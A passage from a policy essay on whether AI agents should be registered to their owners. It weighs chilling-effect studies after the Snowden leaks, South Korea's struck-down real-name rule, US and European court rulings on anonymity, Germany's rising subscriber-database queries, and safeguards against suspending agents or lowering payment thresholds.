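Researchers who study self-censorship have to measure what people didn't do. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer helped develop the theory that the threat of punishment or surveillance can have a "chilling effect" on lawful speech. In 1978, he admitted that the theory's assumptions about behaviour were probably unprovable. In June 2013, however, leaks by Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency (NSA) was monitoring, which gave researchers a date when people's beliefs about surveillance suddenly changed.

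In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) used that date to study 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and the Taliban. The subjects came from a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. A separate group of 415 internet users rated the subjects on a five-point scale. The average rating was 1.95 for the risk of trouble with the government, but 2.62 for how likely they would be to avoid a subject if they knew the government was monitoring people online.

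The articles had more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. The monthly average fell by about 19%, from 2.78 million before the leaks to 2.25 million afterwards. Because an average can fall for many reasons, Penney also fitted a model that separates a sudden drop from a gradual trend:

views = *a* + *b* × month + *c* × after + *d* × months after

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the monthly trend before the leaks. The variable "after" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on, so *c* measures the immediate change and *d* the change in the trend. Penney ran the model on several groups of articles.

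| Articles | Immediate change in June 2013 | Change in the monthly trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 48 on terrorism | More than 30% down | None that was statistically significant |
| The same without the article on Hamas | Almost 25% down | From rising to falling |
| The 30 most sensitive | 26% down | From rising to falling |
| 23 on domestic security agencies | 19% down | None that was statistically significant |
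| 34 on infrastructure | 2% down | None that was statistically significant |
| English Wikipedia as a whole | 15% down | None that was statistically significant |

Readers seem to have avoided the terrorism articles more than the others, but the size of the effect is uncertain. If all Wikipedia traffic fell by 15%, only about ten percentage points of the 25% drop for terrorism articles need explaining. Traffic to the security articles, the intended comparison group, also fell by 19%. Penney calls that drop statistically insignificant, although the study's appendix gives a p-value of 0.010, which usually counts as significant. It becomes insignificant after a correction for similarity between neighbouring months, while the drop for terrorism articles stays at 25%.

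The evidence for a lasting effect depends on leaving out the article on Hamas, which had 1.2 million views in July 2014, during a war in Gaza. Penney had good reason to exclude it, but its popularity that month shows how strongly news affects such articles. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have increased interest in terrorism just before the leaks, so some of the fall in June may have been a return to normal. Penney also couldn't tell which countries the readers were in or whether they read about the same subjects on other websites.

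*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) examined 282 Google search terms in eleven countries before and after the same leaks, using independent ratings of how sensitive each term was. Penney, citing a 2015 version of the paper, reports that sensitive searches fell by 5%. Tucker acknowledged many possible reasons to expect no effect, including a lack of interest in the revelations, in comments published in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014).

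The search study supports Penney's because it uses different data and covers several countries. But Google Trends shows how popular a search is relative to others, so a term can appear to decline because other searches grew. Both studies also rely on the same date, June 2013, so anything else that changed then could have affected both.

In both studies, people were reacting to news that a government had been secretly monitoring the internet, not to a register. A register with published rules might worry them less, or it might worry them more because every signed request can be traced to a name. An average fall of 5% or 10% could hide a much larger fall among the people with most to lose, such as a nurse looking up what happens to whistleblowers.

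Nobody seems to have run a comparable study of people who use AI agents. A government could make one possible by introducing registration in stages. If customers had to register by different dates depending on the last digit of an account number, as phone users did in Mexico, providers could count how often each group's agents dealt with sensitive subjects. They would have to publish only totals, or the research would create the kind of record it was meant to examine.

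### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea tried something closer to a registry in 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify people's identities before letting them post comments. Lee (2012) reports in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* that the rule followed several celebrity suicides that many people blamed on malicious comments.

The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2* (2023), a translation of the court's 2012 ruling, describes how the rule worked. Most sites sent the user's name and resident registration number to a credit-rating agency, which confirmed the identity. The site could then display the comment under a pseudonym, but it had to keep the identity information until six months after the comment disappeared, possibly forever if nobody deleted it. Sites that disobeyed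 an order to verify users faced fines of up to 30 million won.

At first the rule covered portals and video sites with at least 300,000 daily users and news sites with at least 200,000. In January 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site except blogs and social networks, which remained exempt. The number of sites covered rose from 37 in 2008 to 153 in 2009. Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023) recounts that YouTube avoided the rule by turning off uploads for people who had set their country to Korea.

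The judges concluded from research submitted by the government's own regulator that there was no evidence of a significant fall in defamatory or insulting comments. The ruling doesn't give the figures, so it is hard to know how small a fall the researchers could have detected. The judges also noted that users were moving to foreign sites and to social networks that the rule didn't cover. Abusive users may have moved too, in which case even a clear fall on the covered sites would have overstated the benefit.

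The evidence that the rule silenced people is weaker. Media Today, a news site and one of the applicants, said that fewer people were using its comment boards because of the inconvenience, which doesn't show that they were afraid to comment. The judges thought it highly probable that users who didn't know exactly what the law prohibited would keep quiet rather than give their names. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Korea's experience is therefore stronger evidence that a real-name rule may do little to reduce abuse than that it prevents much honest speech.

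### Agents that speak and agents that trade

Courts have treated anonymous speech very differently from anonymous purchases. Mara's agent handles both when it posts her views on hospital staffing and then buys her a laptop.

In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for distributing unsigned leaflets against a school tax. It held that the First Amendment protects an author's choice to remain anonymous, and that preventing electoral fraud didn't justify such a broad ban on anonymous leaflets. This reasoning would help Mara if a law made her agent publish her name with every post, but it would help less against a sealed registry, because readers would see only a pseudonym.

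The rule in Watchtower v. Village of Stratton (2002) is closer to an agent registry. An Ohio village required people to register with the mayor and get a permit before going door to door to promote a cause, and Jehovah's Witnesses challenged the requirement. The Supreme Court struck it down as it applied to religious and political advocacy, partly because people had to identify themselves to an official before they could speak to their neighbours. However, the Court suggested that preventing fraud might have justified a rule limited to commercial sales and requests for money. A legislature could likewise limit registration to agents that trade, exempting those that only speak.

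These cases are about people speaking for themselves. An agent that posts Mara's own words is probably no different from a printer, but it is less clear whether the same protection applies when the agent writes and posts opinions she has never seen.

American courts are also reluctant to hear people who say only that surveillance discourages them from speaking freely. In Laird v. Tatum (1972), the Supreme Court rejected such a claim about the army's data gathering because the plaintiffs had shown no specific harm. It dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance on similar grounds in 2013. Someone who is merely uneasy about a voluntary registry might fail for the same reason, but someone legally required to register would have a much more concrete complaint.

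The Korean ruling applies most directly to sealed names. The regulator argued that the rule didn't infringe anonymity because nobody had to show their real name in public. All eight judges of the Constitutional Court of Korea disagreed, holding that a duty to identify yourself to the website already restricts anonymous speech. The court thought the police could usually find offenders through network addresses and other traces, and that sites could remove or temporarily block harmful posts. It also objected that the rule treated all citizens as potential wrongdoers and prevented foreigners without a registration number from commenting.

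Much of this reasoning would apply to a rule that agents must be registered before they can post, even if the names were held in escrow. It would apply much less to an agent that buys a laptop, because the court gave so much weight to free speech. The Korean court has also distinguished between forums. It later upheld identity checks on public institutions' own message boards by five votes to four, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

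European law is more favourable to registers. Patrick and Jonas Breyer, German civil-liberties campaigners, challenged a law that made phone companies store the names, addresses and birth dates of people with prepaid SIM cards. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against them by six votes to one in *Case of Breyer v. Germany* (2020), emphasising that the law covered only subscribers' details and not whom they called, where they were or what they said. The court considered the case under the right to private life and declined to decide whether freedom of expression includes a right to use telecommunications anonymously.

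In *No right to anonymous communications*, Patrick Breyer called the ruling "a black day for whistleblowers and press informants". Vermeulen (2020), a legal researcher, thought the judges had used EU case law when it suited them but were not wrong about the result.

A register that contained only the names behind trading agents would probably have a good chance of being upheld under Breyer if the law limited access to it. But a duty on every clinic and newspaper to record each visit by an agent looks more like the data retention laws that the EU's Court of Justice has rejected than like a list of SIM owners. In 2014 the court struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of everybody's communications for six months to two years. In 2016 it held that fighting serious crime can't justify keeping all traffic and location data indiscriminately. Europe's courts could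 therefore accept the register but reject the attribution records that would make it useful for tracing.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came close to saying this in 2012, when it considered the same SIM law. It accepted the database because names and numbers alone don't show what people have done. But it added that modern technology doesn't justify recording as many of citizens' activities as possible so that the state can reconstruct them later.

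### Germany's subscriber database

Function creep is the gradual expansion of a record's use beyond the purpose that justified it. Germany's subscriber database is a rare case in which one register can be followed for years. More than 100 public authorities can ask the Federal Network Agency who owns a phone number, and the agency retrieves the answer automatically from the phone companies' records. In *Automatisiertes Auskunftsverfahren*, the German news site netzpolitik.org reports the yearly number of requests.

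| Year | Requests |
| --- | --- |
| 2012 | 7 million |
| 2015 | Over 7 million |
| 2016 | Over 10 million |
| 2018 | Almost 14 million |
| 2020 | Over 17 million |
| 2021 | Almost 24 million |
| 2022 | 23 million |
| 2023 | Almost 26 million |
| 2024 | Almost 27 million |
| 2025 | Over 35 million |

The authorities made more than one request every second in 2025, about five times as many as in 2012. The Breyers cited a different official count, of data sets rather than requests, which reached 34.83 million in 2015, so the two series can't be combined.

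Automation makes this volume possible. If an employee had to spend 15 minutes on each of the 35 million requests, Germany would need about 4,400 full-time employees to answer them. In the system the Constitutional Court examined, the phone company didn't learn about a request and the authority didn't have to give a reason for it. The judges noted that this protected subscribers from gossip but also removed the restraint of having someone else watch the authority.

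The figures measure how much the authorities use the database, not what they use it for. One fraud investigation can involve thousands of numbers, and some of the increase may reflect more online crime. The figures are therefore good evidence that authorities search routinely when searching is easy, but only weak evidence of function creep.

The Constitutional Court accepted the database mainly as a tool for criminal prosecution, but the law let authorities use it for their statutory duties in general. Customs officers could use it to investigate undeclared work, and the foreign intelligence service could use it to vet its own staff. Legislators had written the law's purposes very broadly from the start, so these uses were not a later departure from it.

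Germany also extended identity card checks to existing phone customers. When parliament amended the law in 2016, the interior ministry ruled out such checks, according to netzpolitik.org, but the Federal Network Agency later demanded them. The agency's report for 2023 describes how it shut off lines registered under pseudonyms. People who had relied on the ministry's assurance lost their anonymous numbers.

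A registry of agents would attract similar demands. A tax office might want to know who runs agents that sell things, and a welfare office might want to know whether a claimant's agent has been buying luxuries. Film studios might want the names behind agents that download films. Deutsche Telekom says that requests for the owners of internet addresses, which the phone figures don't include, mostly concern copyright infringement. Each new use may seem reasonable, and each is easy to add because the registry already holds the names.

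A legislature can make function creep visible by requiring a stated purpose for every request and publishing the number of requests for each purpose. Few people might object if requests doubled because of bank fraud, but more might well object if the increase came from parking fines.

### Who can switch an agent off

An agent's credential can be revoked without identifying its owner, so safeguards that protect names don't prevent revocation. Even if three of five custodians had to cooperate to identify Mara, a single official who controlled revocation could disable her agent. If her bank, her clinic and the union all required a credential, her agent could lose access to all three without anyone learning who she was.

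The proposals so far handle this power differently. Under Senator Warner's bill, if the US Federal Trade Commission removed a provider from its register, the agents of that provider's customers would lose access to large platforms through the official interface, even though the customers had done nothing wrong and might have no part in the case. China's divided system still has no settled rules on who may order all of one person's agents blocked or how that person could appeal.

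A successful appeal can come too late to undo the harm of a suspension. Suppose a political party uses 200 agents to answer voters' questions, and an official suspends them three days before an election because of a fraud complaint. If a judge finds the complaint baseless and restores the agents two weeks later, the party will still have gone without them for the last days of the campaign.

In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a case about a film licensing board, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof and that any restraint before a court decides must be brief. This is a useful model for an agent registry. An official could suspend an agent for 48 hours, and the registry would restore it automatically unless a judge extended the suspension.

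Automatic restoration would sometimes help criminals, especially if the court were slow. A registry could reduce this risk by issuing separate credentials for payments and messages. It could then stop an agent suspected of fraud from spending money while still letting it answer voters. If the agent was deceiving people through its messages, the registry might still have to suspend both credentials, and a judge should quickly decide whether it can.

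Appeals also threaten anonymity, because someone who has to give a court their name to get an agent back loses the pseudonym's protection. Mara could instead sign the appeal with the agent's private key to show that it came from whoever controls the agent. The registry could send its reasons to the agent's address and restore the credential without revealing her name. If the dispute were about whether a real person was behind the agent, the custodian could confirm this without identifying her.

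Blocking all of a person's agents should be subject to stricter rules than suspending one. A wider block is sometimes justified, because a fraudster might switch to another agent. But a person who depends on agents to read documents or deal with officials could be shut out of much of ordinary life. A court should hear that person, through a lawyer if they want to stay anonymous, before making the block permanent.

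### Fraud, harassment and limited registration

Anonymity also protects people who do harm, and agents could let them do more of it. Someone who once had to write every abusive message could have 100 agents write them all night. A law that gives victims no way to find the person responsible can violate their rights.

In K.U. v. Finland (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had failed to protect a 12-year-old boy's private life. In 1999 an unknown person had posted an advertisement in the boy's name on a dating site. The internet provider knew which customer was behind it but refused to tell the police, and Finnish law gave the courts no way to compel it.

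This is a strong argument for tracing, but not necessarily for a registry, since the provider already had the information and Finland only needed a law that let a court demand it. A registry would be more useful if the harasser ran agents on a home computer with no provider account, but such a person might not register. A rule that forced everyone else to identify themselves before posting would also resemble the one Korea's court struck down.

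A forum could deal with much harassment without holding names in escrow by accepting only credentials that give each person a single pseudonym there. If one person used 100 agents to post abuse, the moderators could ban that person. But the victim still couldn't sue or tell the police whom to arrest, which is a serious drawback. A forum where threats are common might reasonably decide that such pseudonyms aren't enough.

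Limited registration can leave most speech alone by applying only to certain transactions. A law might require a registered agent for payments above €1,000. Buying the €1,400 laptop through an agent would then require registration, but Mara's agent could still contact the clinic, join the union for a small fee and send documents to the newspaper without registering. The law would also have to stop services from demanding registration for anything else, or cautious forum operators might require it for every comment. In the United States, platforms might argue that such a ban interfered with their right to decide whose posts to carry.

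Some transactions are also a form of political expression. An agent might pay €3,000 to print leaflets or hire buses for a protest, and registration would give the state a list of the people who fund its opponents. A legislature could exempt these payments, but a fraudster could avoid registration by describing a purchase as political. The legislature could instead keep the payments registered and require stronger grounds before anyone sees the names, but this would protect campaigners only as far as they trusted the courts.

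A payment threshold protects small purchases only if it isn't lowered. South Korea's government changed its threshold for websites by decree, and the number covered quadrupled within a year. A legislature that sets the limit at €1,000 should write the figure into the law, so that lowering it to €10 requires a vote.
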